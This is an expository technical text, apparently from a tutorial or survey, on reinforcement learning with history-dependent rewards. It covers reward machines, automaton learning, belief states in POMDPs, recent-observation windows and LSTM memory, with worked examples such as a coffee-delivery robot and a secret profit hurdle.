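Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example of a successful episode:

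| Move | New cell | Event | New machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | (4, 6) | None | No coffee | – |
| Left | (3, 6) | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Right | (4, 6) | None | Has coffee | 0 |
| Down | (4, 5) | None | Has coffee | 0 |
| Down | (4, 4) | Office | End | 1 |

The agent visits cell (4, 6) twice. It has to go left the first time and down the second, so a memoryless policy could follow this route only by chance. Adding the machine state distinguishes the two visits, so each can have its own best action.

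The bonus example also fits into a small machine if the labelling function can see each quarter's profit:

| Machine state | Profit 0 | Profit 2 | Profit 4 | Profit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to "low", reward 0 | – | Go to "high", reward 4 | – |
| Low | End, reward 0 | End, reward 12 | – | End, reward 16 |
| High | End, reward 0 | End, reward 2 | – | End, reward 16 |

The dashes mark profits that can't occur in that quarter. The machine works for both the luck version and the choice version, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether a coin or the agent produced the first profit.

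Before training, a designer can check a handwritten machine by running it over logged episodes and comparing its rewards with the real ones. A mismatch means the machine or the labelling function is wrong.

An agent with a reward machine may not need to receive rewards after training, unlike an agent with a running total of rewards. It still needs a working labelling function, because failing to detect the coffee would leave the machine in the wrong state.

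### Combining the machine with the environment

The agent acts on the augmented state (s, h), which combines the environment's state with the machine's. Researchers call the resulting process the product of the two. Its transition probabilities are

P′((s′, h′) | (s, h), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if h′ = δ(h, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The machine adds no randomness, because the environment's step determines the events and the events determine the next machine state. As with running totals, the product of the environment and the machine is an ordinary MDP. Rens and colleagues prove that every policy for the original problem has a counterpart in this MDP that has the same expected reward.

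The product has one state for each pair of environment state and machine state. The office has 108 cells and the coffee machine has two non-terminal states, so the product has 216 states. With four actions, the agent has to learn 864 Q-values instead of 432. Terminal machine states add no Q-values to learn, because the episode ends there.

The number of states grows quickly when an agent has several history-dependent rewards, each with its own machine. Three two-state machines have 8 joint states, and ten have 1,024, which would give the office 110,592 augmented states.

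### Replaying each step in every machine state

An agent that treats every pair (s, h) as unrelated has to learn to navigate the office twice, once without coffee and once with it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues avoid this with counterfactual experiences. After each real step, their agent works out what would have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states, and learns from those results too.

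Let e = L(s, a, s′) be the events of the real step. For every ordinary machine state k, the agent updates

Q(s, k, a) ← Q(s, k, a) + η [ ρ(k, e) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, δ(k, e), a′) − Q(s, k, a) ]

It leaves out the max term if the step ends the episode in that case.

Suppose the agent enters the office without coffee by moving down from (4, 5). It receives a reward of 0, but the same move with coffee would have earned 1, so with a learning rate of 1 the agent sets the value of "down" at (4, 5) with coffee to 1. If it later moves down from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, it sets the value of "down" at (4, 6) with coffee to γ. In this way, it can learn the route from the coffee machine to the office before it has ever found the coffee.

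Like the rewritten experience in the Pong experiment, these invented experiences are accurate because the memory doesn't affect the environment.

Counterfactual experiences need off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from actions that another policy chose. The agent chose its action for the real machine state and might have acted differently in the counterfactual one, such as when it already had coffee in hand. Q-learning can still use the experience because its target uses the best next action, regardless of how the agent chose the current one. A method such as PPO, which needs data from the current policy, would weight the replayed actions wrongly. Monte Carlo returns have a similar problem because they depend on later actions that were also chosen for other machine states.

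Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent makes one update per machine state at every step. If there are too many machine states, it can make updates for only some of them, as in the version that Alamdari and colleagues developed for fair allocation. An agent that uses a neural network adds the extra experiences to its replay buffer.

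Another way to use the machine's structure is to train a separate policy for each move between machine states, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This is fast but can settle on a bad route, because each separate policy is trained to finish its own part as soon as possible. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The agent goes to the first and needs 15 steps instead of 9.

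Reward shaping avoids that problem. The designer gives each machine state h a potential Φ(h) and adds γΦ(h′) − Φ(h) to the reward. If γ = 1 and "has coffee" has a potential of 0.5 while all other states have 0, the agent earns 0.5 for picking up the coffee and 0.5 for delivering it. If it breaks a decoration on the way, it loses the first 0.5. The total is still 1 for a delivery and 0 for a broken decoration, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets feedback sooner. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials automatically by treating the machine itself as a small MDP.

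### What a finite machine cannot remember

Finite automata can recognise only certain sets of histories, called regular languages. "Coffee, then office" is one, and so is "exactly three visits to the office". Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory is enough if and only if two conditions hold:

- The function that the memory has to support takes only finitely many values.
- For each value, the histories that produce it form a regular language.

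The theorem concerns a function that measures how well each person is doing in a fair division, but the reasoning also applies to rewards. If the conditions hold, the designer can build one automaton for each value and run them side by side. At any moment exactly one automaton recognises the history, which identifies the value. Conversely, a finite environment and a finite memory have only finitely many joint states, so they can produce only finitely many values. The joint process is itself an automaton that recognises the histories that produce each value.

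Unlimited counting violates the second condition. Suppose a robot receives some number of coffee requests, then makes some deliveries, and earns 1 at the end if the two numbers match. A machine with 10 states must be in the same state after two different numbers of requests between 0 and 10, say 3 and 7. It then gives the same reward after three deliveries in both cases, although the robot should earn 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A machine with more states fails in the same way when the number of requests can be large enough.

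A finite automaton can handle limited counting. A reward for every third visit needs three machine states, because the count can restart after each reward. Counts are also limited when the episode length is. In the example of 24 doughnuts for three children, the running totals have 2,925 possible combinations, so a finite machine exists. With a neural network, though, it is usually better to supply the three totals as numbers, because 2,925 separate labels would not encode the similarity between having 7 doughnuts and having 8.

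An average reward violates the first condition, since it can take infinitely many values over unlimited time. It needs only two numbers as memory, but they have no upper limit. Richer machines can combine the two approaches, as *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) does by adding counters. A single counter that goes up with each request and down with each delivery would solve the robot's problem.

### Learning the machine by experiment

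If the reward rule is unknown, the agent has to discover which histories it needs to tell apart. Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm does this by testing whether the same continuation earns different rewards after two histories.

In the bonus example, the learner might begin by comparing the two first-quarter profits using a successful gamble:

| First-quarter profit | Reward if the next profit is 6 | Reward if the next profit is 2 |
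|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |

The first test gives 16 in both rows, so the learner puts both histories in one machine state. If the agent later plays steady after each kind of quarter, at least one reward will contradict this machine. The learner then adds a profit of 2 to its tests, finds rewards of 12 and 2, and splits the state in two.

L* relies on answers to two kinds of question: what reward a given sequence of events would produce, and whether its current machine is correct. It finds the right machine after polynomially many questions in the machine's size. But in reinforcement learning, the agent has to answer the reward questions by acting, and it can't always make a chosen sequence happen. If each of ten moves succeeds with probability 0.6, the whole sequence succeeds about once in 165 attempts.

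Rens and colleagues reduce this effort by assuming that the agent already knows the environment's transition probabilities, though not the rewards. It can then calculate which policy is most likely to produce the required sequence, or which needs the fewest steps on average. If each attempt succeeds with probability α, the agent will produce the sequence at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, 22 attempts give a probability of about 90 per cent. The agent starts again as soon as an attempt goes wrong, so the method suits only systems that it can reset.

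In one example, an agent can buy a treasure map, hire a guide, collect the treasure and sell it to a jeweller, for rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180. The agent doesn't know that the order matters. Once it has a candidate machine, it follows the best policy for that machine until a reward differs from the machine's prediction, and then goes back to experimenting.

Nobody can tell the agent directly whether its machine is correct, so Rens and colleagues ask an expert for an average reward that the agent should be able to achieve. If the best policy for the current machine has a lower expected average, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until its experience contradicts the machine. They proved that if the expert's figure is achievable, the agent will eventually average at least that much. If the figure is too low, the agent may keep a machine that correctly predicts the rewards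 of its current policy but is wrong about a better policy that it never tries.

### Learning from stored episodes

State merging works with whatever episodes the agent has already collected. It starts with a large tree with a separate state for every distinct beginning of an episode, then merges pairs of states that the data do not distinguish. Merging lets the automaton generalise to new histories, but a wrong merge early on can make later merges wrong too.

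Gaon and Brafman compared state merging with L* in two environments. They combined each with Q-learning and with R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and assumes that actions it hasn't tried enough will earn the highest possible reward. None of the combinations was given the transition probabilities. If the agent failed to produce a sequence for L* after a set number of attempts, it recorded that the sequence earned no reward.

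In their slot-machine problem, L* did much better, because the agent can produce any sequence simply by playing it. On a 5 by 5 grid, where a robot cleans stains and picks up fruit, the best method depended on the reward. The table gives the approximate number of steps until each agent reached its best policy, in runs of 25 million steps:

| Reward for picking up fruit | Correct machine supplied | L* | State merging |
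|---|---|---|---|
| After cleaning all stains (R-max) | 2 million | Little progress | 8 million, slightly below the best policy |
| The same, for the first fruit only and paid three steps late (Q-learning) | 3 million | Poor result | 3 million |
| Straight after two moves to the right | 6 million | 10 million | Stuck on a worse policy |

The robot's moves succeed only 60 per cent of the time, so L* rarely got the sequences it needed for the rewards that involve cleaning. In the first task it built a large machine that fitted the details of one map. When two history-dependent rewards were available at once, neither method found the best policy. R-max with the correct machines found it after about 5 million steps.

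Gaon and Brafman proved that the L* version finds an optimal policy in the limit if the reward depends on a regular language and the agent always has some chance of choosing each action. The experiments suggest that exploration is the practical obstacle. Ordinary exploration tries every action in every state, but the agent must try different sequences to discover a hidden rule about order. After it finds one rewarded sequence, Q-learning makes the agent repeat it, so the stored episodes contain little information about other rewards.

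Their method also assumes that the same history always earns the same reward. If a reward depends partly on chance, the program may add unnecessary machine states to fit the random variation. Designers who can describe the rule are therefore better off writing the machine themselves than having the agent learn it.

### When the smallest machine is useless

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Reward Machines* that looking for the smallest machine that reproduces all the observed rewards can fail when the agent doesn't see the full state of the environment.

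In their example, a hallway connects three rooms, and the agent sees only what is in its current room. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and eating it earns a reward of 1. If "ate a cookie" is one of the events, a machine with a single state reproduces every reward by outputting 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. But a single state stores no history, so it can't help an agent that has just found the green room empty work out that it should go to the blue room.

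The smallest machine is enough in a true NMRDP, where only the reward depends on missing information. In the cookie problem the missing information is the cookie's position, which affects the agent's next observation. The machine therefore has to predict observations as well as rewards. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues call a machine perfect if, for every history,

Pr(next observation, reward | full history, action) = Pr(next observation, reward | current observation, h, action)

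The perfect machine for the cookie problem has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms but the agent doesn't know which, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. An optimal policy for a perfect machine is provably also optimal for the original problem. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, where a belief state is the probability the agent gives to each possible hidden state.

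Testing this condition directly would require a full predictive model, so they look for a machine that leaves as few possibilities as it can for the next set of events. For each machine state and current set of events, they count how many different sets of events came next in the data. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these counts over all recorded steps, and lower is better.

Suppose the agent is in the hallway and about to enter a room. With the one-state machine, five things can come next: the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. Each step like this adds log 5 ≈ 1.61 to the score. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the green room, only three things can come next, and the step adds log 3 ≈ 1.10.

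Even for this score, finding the best machine is a hard search problem. On 120 test problems with a limit of ten minutes each, exact solvers tended to do best with small datasets, while a simple local search usually did best with 100,000 or more recorded steps. The local search starts with a random machine, repeatedly makes the change to a single transition that most improves the score, and restarts from another random machine when no change helps.

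The agent alternates between learning the machine and learning to act. If something happens that the machine doesn't allow, the program searches again for a better machine. If it finds one, the agent learns its policy from scratch. In three small environments, these agents could outperform agents with recurrent networks.

Counterfactual experiences also become less reliable when part of the environment is hidden. An agent that sees a cookie in the green room can't replay that step as if there were no cookie, because the step couldn't have happened without one. Toro Icarte and colleagues replay a step only in machine states where the data show that its events are possible. This removes the impossible cases but doesn't correct for events that are possible in two machine states and much more likely in one.

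### Learning from fewer steps

A machine also helps agents that, like R-max, build a model of their environment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* introduces QR-Max, an algorithm that learns the environment and the machine separately instead of relearning the environment for every machine state.

Suppose the office has 108 cells and 4 actions, the machine has 10 states, and the agent needs 39 samples of each action in each cell before it treats its estimate as reliable. Ordinary R-max needs up to 108 × 10 × 4 × 39 = 168,480 samples. QR-Max needs up to 108 × 4 × 39 = 16,848 samples for the environment and 108 × 10 = 1,080 for the machine, a total of 17,928. The machine needs only one sample of each case because it isn't random. QR-Max is proven, with high probability, to act far from optimally in only a polynomial number of steps.

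The experiments used three grids with different tasks. The table shows the average number of steps until the agent's policy was statistically indistinguishable from the optimal one:

| Algorithm | 10 × 10 grid | 12 × 9 office | 15 × 15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-max on the product | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| Q-learning with counterfactual experiences | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |
| QR-Max | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
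| QR-Max with the machine's rules supplied | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |

In the office, learning the environment separately reduced the number of steps by a factor of 11. Supplying the automaton's rules, which let the agent also use counterfactual experiences, reduced it by another factor of nearly 8. In the maze, a nearby coffee machine gives a reward of 1 and a better one gives 1,000. Q-learning spent millions of steps on the nearby one, so counterfactual experiences alone don't solve exploration.

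QR-Max needs the current machine state as input, but it doesn't need the machine's rules in advance. It therefore suits a designer who has written the machine, but it doesn't replace methods for discovering an unknown one.

### Machines without a labelling function

Writing the labelling function can be more work than writing the machine, especially if the agent sees only raw numbers such as coordinates. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces events with conditions on the environment's state. For instance, a machine might change state when 2 ≤ x < 3 and 5 ≤ y < 6, so nobody has to define that area as "the office".

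Their program can also learn these conditions. It begins with a one-state machine and compares the predicted reward with the real one at every step. When they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver then looks for a machine that agrees with all the counterexamples, trying one state first, then two, and so on. The user supplies only a general form for the conditions, such as a box with unknown edges, and the number of conditions allowed per machine state.

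In one of Krug and Neider's tasks, an agent has to visit two offices in the right order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. They report that their agents beat the ordinary reinforcement learning baselines and matched existing reward-machine methods, which depend on a labelling function. They also proved that the learned machine eventually predicts the same rewards as the true one, if the user supplies suitable conditions and the agent keeps seeing every possible sequence of states.

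The conditions apply only to the environment's state, so they can't depend on anything the state leaves out. In the bonus example, the state is only "quarter 1" or "quarter 2", so the designer would first have to add profit to the state. The constraint solver also requires predicted and real rewards to match exactly, so no machine would be consistent with rewards that vary by chance. The solver looks for the smallest machine, so it may return a useless one if part of the environment is hidden, as in the cookie problem.

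*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also addresses the case in which both the machine and the labelling function are unknown.

### Noisy event detectors

Most methods assume that the labelling function is always right. Real detectors make mistakes, and a machine can turn one mistake into a lasting error. Suppose a sensor detects 90 per cent of real coffee pickups but also reports one by mistake on 5 per cent of other steps. If the agent really picks up coffee on 1 step in 100, the probability that a report is correct is

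0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

An ordinary machine would move to "has coffee" at the first report, which is probably false, and stay there. The agent would then go to the office without coffee.

Parac and colleagues use the probability of each event instead of a yes-or-no report. The agent uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each machine state is. After the first report, it would estimate about a 15 per cent chance that it has coffee and could keep looking.

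Prob-IRM also learns the machine from noisy episodes. It scores each candidate machine by its length plus a penalty for every episode the machine fails to explain, and looks for the lowest score. It favours machines that explain the episodes with the most certain events, so a few doubtful sensor readings don't force it to add states. When an episode probably contradicts the current machine, it learns a new one. The probabilities also determine shaping rewards, which guide the agent towards the next stage of the task.

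Parac and colleagues tested the method with several levels of noise, on tasks with discrete and continuous states. Agents using it performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than agents with recurrent networks.

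## Treating the reward's memory as a hidden state

Sometimes nobody can compute the memory variable h while the agent is acting. The firm may keep its bonus rule secret, the accounts may arrive late, or a sensor may miss the coffee. The agent can then treat h as a hidden part of the state and estimate it from what it observes. This approach is more general than adding h to the state, but it can require far more computation.

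### POMDPs and belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent can't see directly. It has states x, actions a, transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a) and a reward function R(x, a). It also has a set of observations, and a probability Z(o | x, a, x′) of observing o when action a takes the process from x to x′.

One observation usually doesn't identify the state, so the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent knows P and Z, it can summarize all of this in a belief state b, where b(x) is the probability of state x given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

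b′(x′) = c Σₓ Z(o | x, a, x′) P(x′ | x, a) b(x)

The constant c makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief states form an MDP, called the belief MDP. Its reward is the average Σₓ b(x) R(x, a), and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any optimal policy for it is also optimal for the POMDP. The agent therefore has a Markovian state again, but this state is a list of probabilities, so it can take infinitely many values.

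### From an NMRDP to a POMDP

An NMRDP becomes a POMDP if the hidden state is the pair (s, h) and the agent observes the new environment state s′ and the reward r at each step. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works for reward machines. If the agent can't see which events occurred, its problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states pair an environment state with a machine state.

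In this kind of POMDP, the agent sees s, so it needs a belief only about h. *Time-Optimal Navigation in Uncertain Environments with High-Level Specifications* (2021) describes the same simplification for "mixed observable" processes in general, where a belief is needed only for the hidden part of the state.

The memory also doesn't influence the environment. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, build this into their model: s and a update h, and h affects the reward, but the next environment state depends only on s and a. The factor P(s′ | s, a) is then the same for every h and cancels out of the belief update:

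b′(h′) = c Σ Pr(r | s, a, s′, h) b(h)

The sum runs over the values of h that the update rule turns into h′. Only the reward provides evidence about which value of h was right. In the cookie problem, by contrast, the hidden cookie affects what the agent sees, so an empty room is informative even though it brings no reward.

### When the belief is a certainty

If the agent knows the starting value of h and the update rule, and can see everything the rule uses, its belief starts with probability 1 on a single value, and each update moves all of that probability to the next value. In the bonus example, after a quarter 1 profit of 4, the agent gives probability 1 to "last profit 4". The POMDP then reduces to the augmented state (s, h), and tracking a belief only adds computation. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) makes the same point about reward machines, where the correct belief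 puts all its probability on one machine state if the agent sees the full environment state.

Treating h as hidden is therefore worthwhile only if the agent doesn't know the rule or can't see its inputs. Early and colleagues are interested in rewards that come from people's ratings, where h might be the rater's mood and nobody can write down how it changes.

If the designer can list a few candidate rules, the agent can keep a memory for each rule and the probability that the rule is correct. Suppose a firm pays a bonus either for beating last quarter's profit or for beating the best quarterly profit so far, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent stores both baselines and one probability. After profits of 4, 0 and 2, the first rule pays a bonus and the second doesn't, so the agent can tell from that quarter's reward which rule is correct.

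### A secret profit hurdle

Suppose a firm offers a bonus for beating a hidden profit hurdle. The hurdle is 1 or 3 with equal probability and stays the same for the whole episode. If the agent beats the hurdle, the firm pays the bonus with probability 0.8; otherwise it never pays. The agent plays the steady plan and earns 2.

| Result | Probability if the hurdle is 1 | Probability if the hurdle is 3 | New probability that the hurdle is 1 |
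|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| No bonus | 0.2 | 1 | 1/6 |

The last figure is (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6.

The profit is 2 in every case, so an agent that observes only its profit stays at 1/2 forever. Past rewards must therefore be part of the observation. Descriptions of POMDPs often leave them out. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention the point only in a footnote, adding that one can always include the latest reward in the observation. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) includes past costs in the history for the same reason.

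The belief matters once the agent has a choice. Suppose the bonus is 10, the episode lasts three quarters, and in each quarter the agent can choose the steady plan or the gamble from the bonus example. If b is the probability of the low hurdle, the steady plan has an expected reward of 2 + 8b. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.25 × (6 + 8) = 3.5, because a profit of 6 beats either hurdle. The steady plan is better when b is above 0.1875.

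After one missed bonus, b is 1/6 and the steady plan has an expected reward of 3.33, compared with 3.5 for the gamble. The agent should therefore gamble in the last quarter, but play steady with two quarters left. Playing steady lowers that quarter's expected reward by 0.17, but it has a 2 in 15 chance of earning a bonus, which would prove that the hurdle is low and raise the final quarter's expected reward from 3.5 to 10. That chance adds 0.87 to the expected total. The gamble can't provide this information, because each of its two possible profits beats either both hurdles or neither.

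The best plan averages 18.62 over the three quarters. An agent that ignores past rewards does best by always playing steady, which earns 18. An agent that knew the hurdle from the start would average 20.25.

### Learning the hidden rules from data

The calculation above assumes that the agent knows the two possible hurdles and the 80 per cent chance of payment. In *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021) study agents that have to learn such facts. Each episode uses one of several reward functions, chosen at random at the start, and the agent never finds out which.

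Average rewards aren't enough to learn the possible reward functions. In the hurdle example, the steady plan earns a bonus in 40 per cent of first quarters, but a single known hurdle that paid out 40 per cent of the time would give the same average. If the agent plays steady twice, however, it gets both bonuses in 0.5 × 0.8² = 32 per cent of episodes, whereas independent bonuses would coincide in only 0.4² = 16 per cent.

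Kwon and colleagues' method uses this gap. When two reward functions are equally likely, the gap is the square of half the difference between their bonus probabilities. Here the gap is 0.16, so half the difference is 0.4. The average of the two probabilities is also 0.4, so they are 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

In larger problems, the agent has to estimate such correlations for pairs of state-action combinations, including pairs that can't occur in the same episode. Kwon and colleagues proved that for two reward functions, the number of episodes needed grows with S²A², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and that no algorithm can avoid this growth. The 12 by 9 office has 432 state-action combinations, so S²A² is about 187,000. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) extends the theory to more than two reward functions.

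### Errors that repeat

When the inputs are noisy, a belief update that treats every observation as new evidence can go wrong. Li and colleagues use the example of a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. At one pyrite cell, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to finding gold.

Digging again in the same cell gives the robot no new information about what the cell contains, so the probability that it has gold should stay at 0.6 after the first dig. A simple update that treats each dig as an independent 60 per cent chance instead raises the probability to 0.84 after two digs and 0.99 after five. The robot could then set off for the depot almost certain that it has gold when it is carrying pyrite.

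Li and colleagues address this by training a model to predict the current machine state directly from the whole history, instead of multiplying separate guesses about events. *RM-VLM* (2026) addresses a related problem that arises because its vision model labels each event separately. It adds information about which events tend to occur together to the belief update.

### The cost of planning

Even with a complete model, planning with a hidden state can be much harder than planning with a visible one. In an ordinary MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, dynamic programming takes about S²AH operations. A visible memory with m values multiplies this by only m, because h and the step determine h′, so each pair (s, h) still has at most S successors per action.

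For a general POMDP, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, summarize the known results:

- Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.
- Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard if the policy can also use a clock.
- Finding an approximately optimal policy is also hard in general.

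If the task never ends and rewards are discounted, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy reaches a given value, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*.

Rounding the beliefs to a grid can give an approximate answer. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs over two hidden values, 92,378 over ten, and about 20 million over twenty. This is easy with one secret hurdle. Golowich and colleagues call planning straightforward when there are two hidden reward functions, because the agent needs only s and one number between 0 and 1.

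Dobson and colleagues found a broader condition that makes approximate planning feasible. There must be a way to guess the hidden state from a single observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. An NMRDP with a hidden memory of m values always meets this condition with ρ = 1/m, because the agent sees s and can guess h at random. For a fixed m, their algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. The exponent is proportional to 1/ρ, so the method becomes impractical when m is large.

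Golowich and colleagues had also argued that no algorithm could beat quasipolynomial time, even with informative observations. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted, so a faster algorithm may exist. The PSPACE-hardness and NP-hardness results don't depend on that hypothesis.

### Windows of recent observations

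A much simpler approach is to give the agent its last n observations, actions and rewards. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as a common alternative to a recurrent network. In the bonus example, a window that includes the previous quarter's reward gives the agent the memory it needs, and the designer doesn't have to know the bonus rule.

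A window fails when the reward depends on something that happened before the window began. In Murjani and Patel's maze with the cue, the agent can wait any length of time before running to the far end, so the cue can fall outside the window however large n is. The coffee robot's window can likewise miss an old request.

The secret hurdle shows a less obvious failure. Suppose the agent gets a bonus in quarter 1 and misses one in quarter 2. The hurdle must be low, so it should play steady in quarter 3. If it can see only the previous quarter, it can't distinguish this case from two missed bonuses. Its best plan is to gamble as soon as it misses a bonus, so that having played steady in quarter 2 shows that it got a bonus in quarter 1. This plan averages 18.2, compared with 18.62 for an agent that can see both earlier quarters.

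Golowich and colleagues proved that a short window is nearly enough if every observation is informative, meaning that any two different beliefs give noticeably different probabilities for the next observation. An error in an old belief then shrinks exponentially, so the agent can start from a rough guess several steps back and update it from there. *To Distill or Decide?* defines its approximate belief state this way.

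History-dependent rewards often violate that condition. If the coffee robot receives no reward until it delivers a cup, nothing it observes before then depends on whether a request is open. Dobson and colleagues' method still works in such cases because it doesn't require old information to become irrelevant.

Longer windows also need much larger tables. In the office, each step has 108 × 4 × 2 = 864 combinations of cell, action and reward, so a table for three-step windows could need about 645 million rows. A neural network avoids the table, but it has to learn which parts of the window matter.

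### Regular decision processes

In a regular decision process, a finite automaton reads the history, and the automaton's state determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Brafman and De Giacomo introduced the idea in 2019. Murjani and Patel place it between MDPs and POMDPs because the agent can't see the automaton's state, but what the agent has seen and done fully determines that state.

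In a regular decision process, unlike in an NMRDP, transitions can depend on history too. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) gives the example of a robot that moves east along the bottom row of a grid. If it has just moved east into the middle cell, its next move east succeeds with probability only 0.1. A designer who knows the automaton that tracks the history can add its state to the observation and solve an ordinary MDP, just as with a reward machine.

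If the automaton is unknown, the agent has to learn it from data that may not be informative enough. Existing guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset assume that the policy that collected the data reveals the differences between automaton states. Murjani and Patel found that this assumption failed in three of their four test environments. In each case, adding the experiment their algorithm identified was enough to make the assumption hold.

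The secret hurdle doesn't fit this model exactly if the episode can go on forever. Each missed bonus under the steady plan divides the odds of a low hurdle by 5, so the probability goes from 1/2 to 1/6, 1/26, 1/126 and so on. No finite automaton can store all these values.

### Approximate information states

The agent can treat three or more missed bonuses as one case with very little change in expected reward. The steady plan is worth 2 + 8/126 ≈ 2.06 after three misses, and between 2 and 2.06 after any larger number. With this grouping, the agent needs only five memory values: no misses, one, two, three or more, and "has received a bonus".

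Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give a general theory of such summaries. An information state is any function of the history that is enough to compute the expected reward and predict its own next value. Belief states and the augmented state (s, h) both qualify. The paper also gives a second definition, in which the agent can update the summary step by step and use it to predict the next observation.

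An approximate information state needs to meet these requirements only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues proved that planning with one loses a bounded amount of return, and that an agent can learn one from data. A designer can therefore test whether a summary is good enough by checking that adding more history barely improves its predictions of the reward and of its own next value. A recurrent network can learn such a summary.

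### When to treat the memory as hidden

A designer can first calculate what an agent would earn if it could see h. In the secret-hurdle problem this is 20.25, so no memory can add more than 2.25 to the 18 that an agent earns without one. If the possible gain is small, a memoryless policy may be good enough. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the designer knows:

| Situation | What to add to the agent's state |
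|---|---|
| Known rule, visible inputs | The memory variable h |
| A few candidate rules, visible inputs | One memory and one probability per rule |
| Known rule, noisy inputs with known error rates | A belief about h |
| Unknown rule that depends only on the last few steps | A window that includes rewards |
| Unknown rule with a small finite memory, and varied data | A learned automaton |
| Unknown rule, and none of the above | A learned summary, such as a recurrent network's internal vector |

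The agent's belief also depends on the probabilities the designer supplies. If the firm actually pays only 20 per cent of the bonuses the agent has earned, one missed bonus should lower the probability of the low hurdle from 1/2 to 4/9. An agent that assumes 80 per cent would lower it to 1/6 and start gambling too soon.

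## Training a policy with an LSTM or another recurrent network

When a designer can't write down the memory variable or a model of the hidden state, a neural network can learn its own summary of the past. A recurrent policy keeps this summary in an internal vector. At each step, the network updates the vector using the newest input, then chooses an action from the result. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, presents this as the alternative to adding explicit variables to the state.

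*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the usual interpretation of the network's internal vector as an approximation of the belief state. In an NMRDP where the agent sees everything the reward rule uses, the belief state puts all its probability on one state, so the vector only has to hold the memory variable h. The designer doesn't need to know what h is, but the network has to learn it during training.

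### How an LSTM stores a number

A simple recurrent network passes its whole internal vector through the same weights at every step, so stored numbers tend to fade or get overwritten. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, avoids this with a separate vector c, the cell state, and three gates that control access to it. *Modelling Neuronal Behaviour with Time Series Regression* (2021) credits the design to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the later addition of the forget gate to Felix Gers. In the standard version, the network calculates these quantities at each step:

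- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁yₜ₋₁ + b₁)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂yₜ₋₁ + b₂)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃yₜ₋₁ + b₃)
- candidate: gₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄yₜ₋₁ + b₄)
- cell state: cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ gₜ
- output: yₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

Here xₜ is the new input, and training sets the weights W and U and the biases b. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (Most papers write h for the output y.)

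| Gate | Near 0 | Near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Erases the old cell value | Keeps it |
| Input | Ignores the candidate | Adds it to the cell |
| Output | Hides the cell from the rest of the network | Passes it on |

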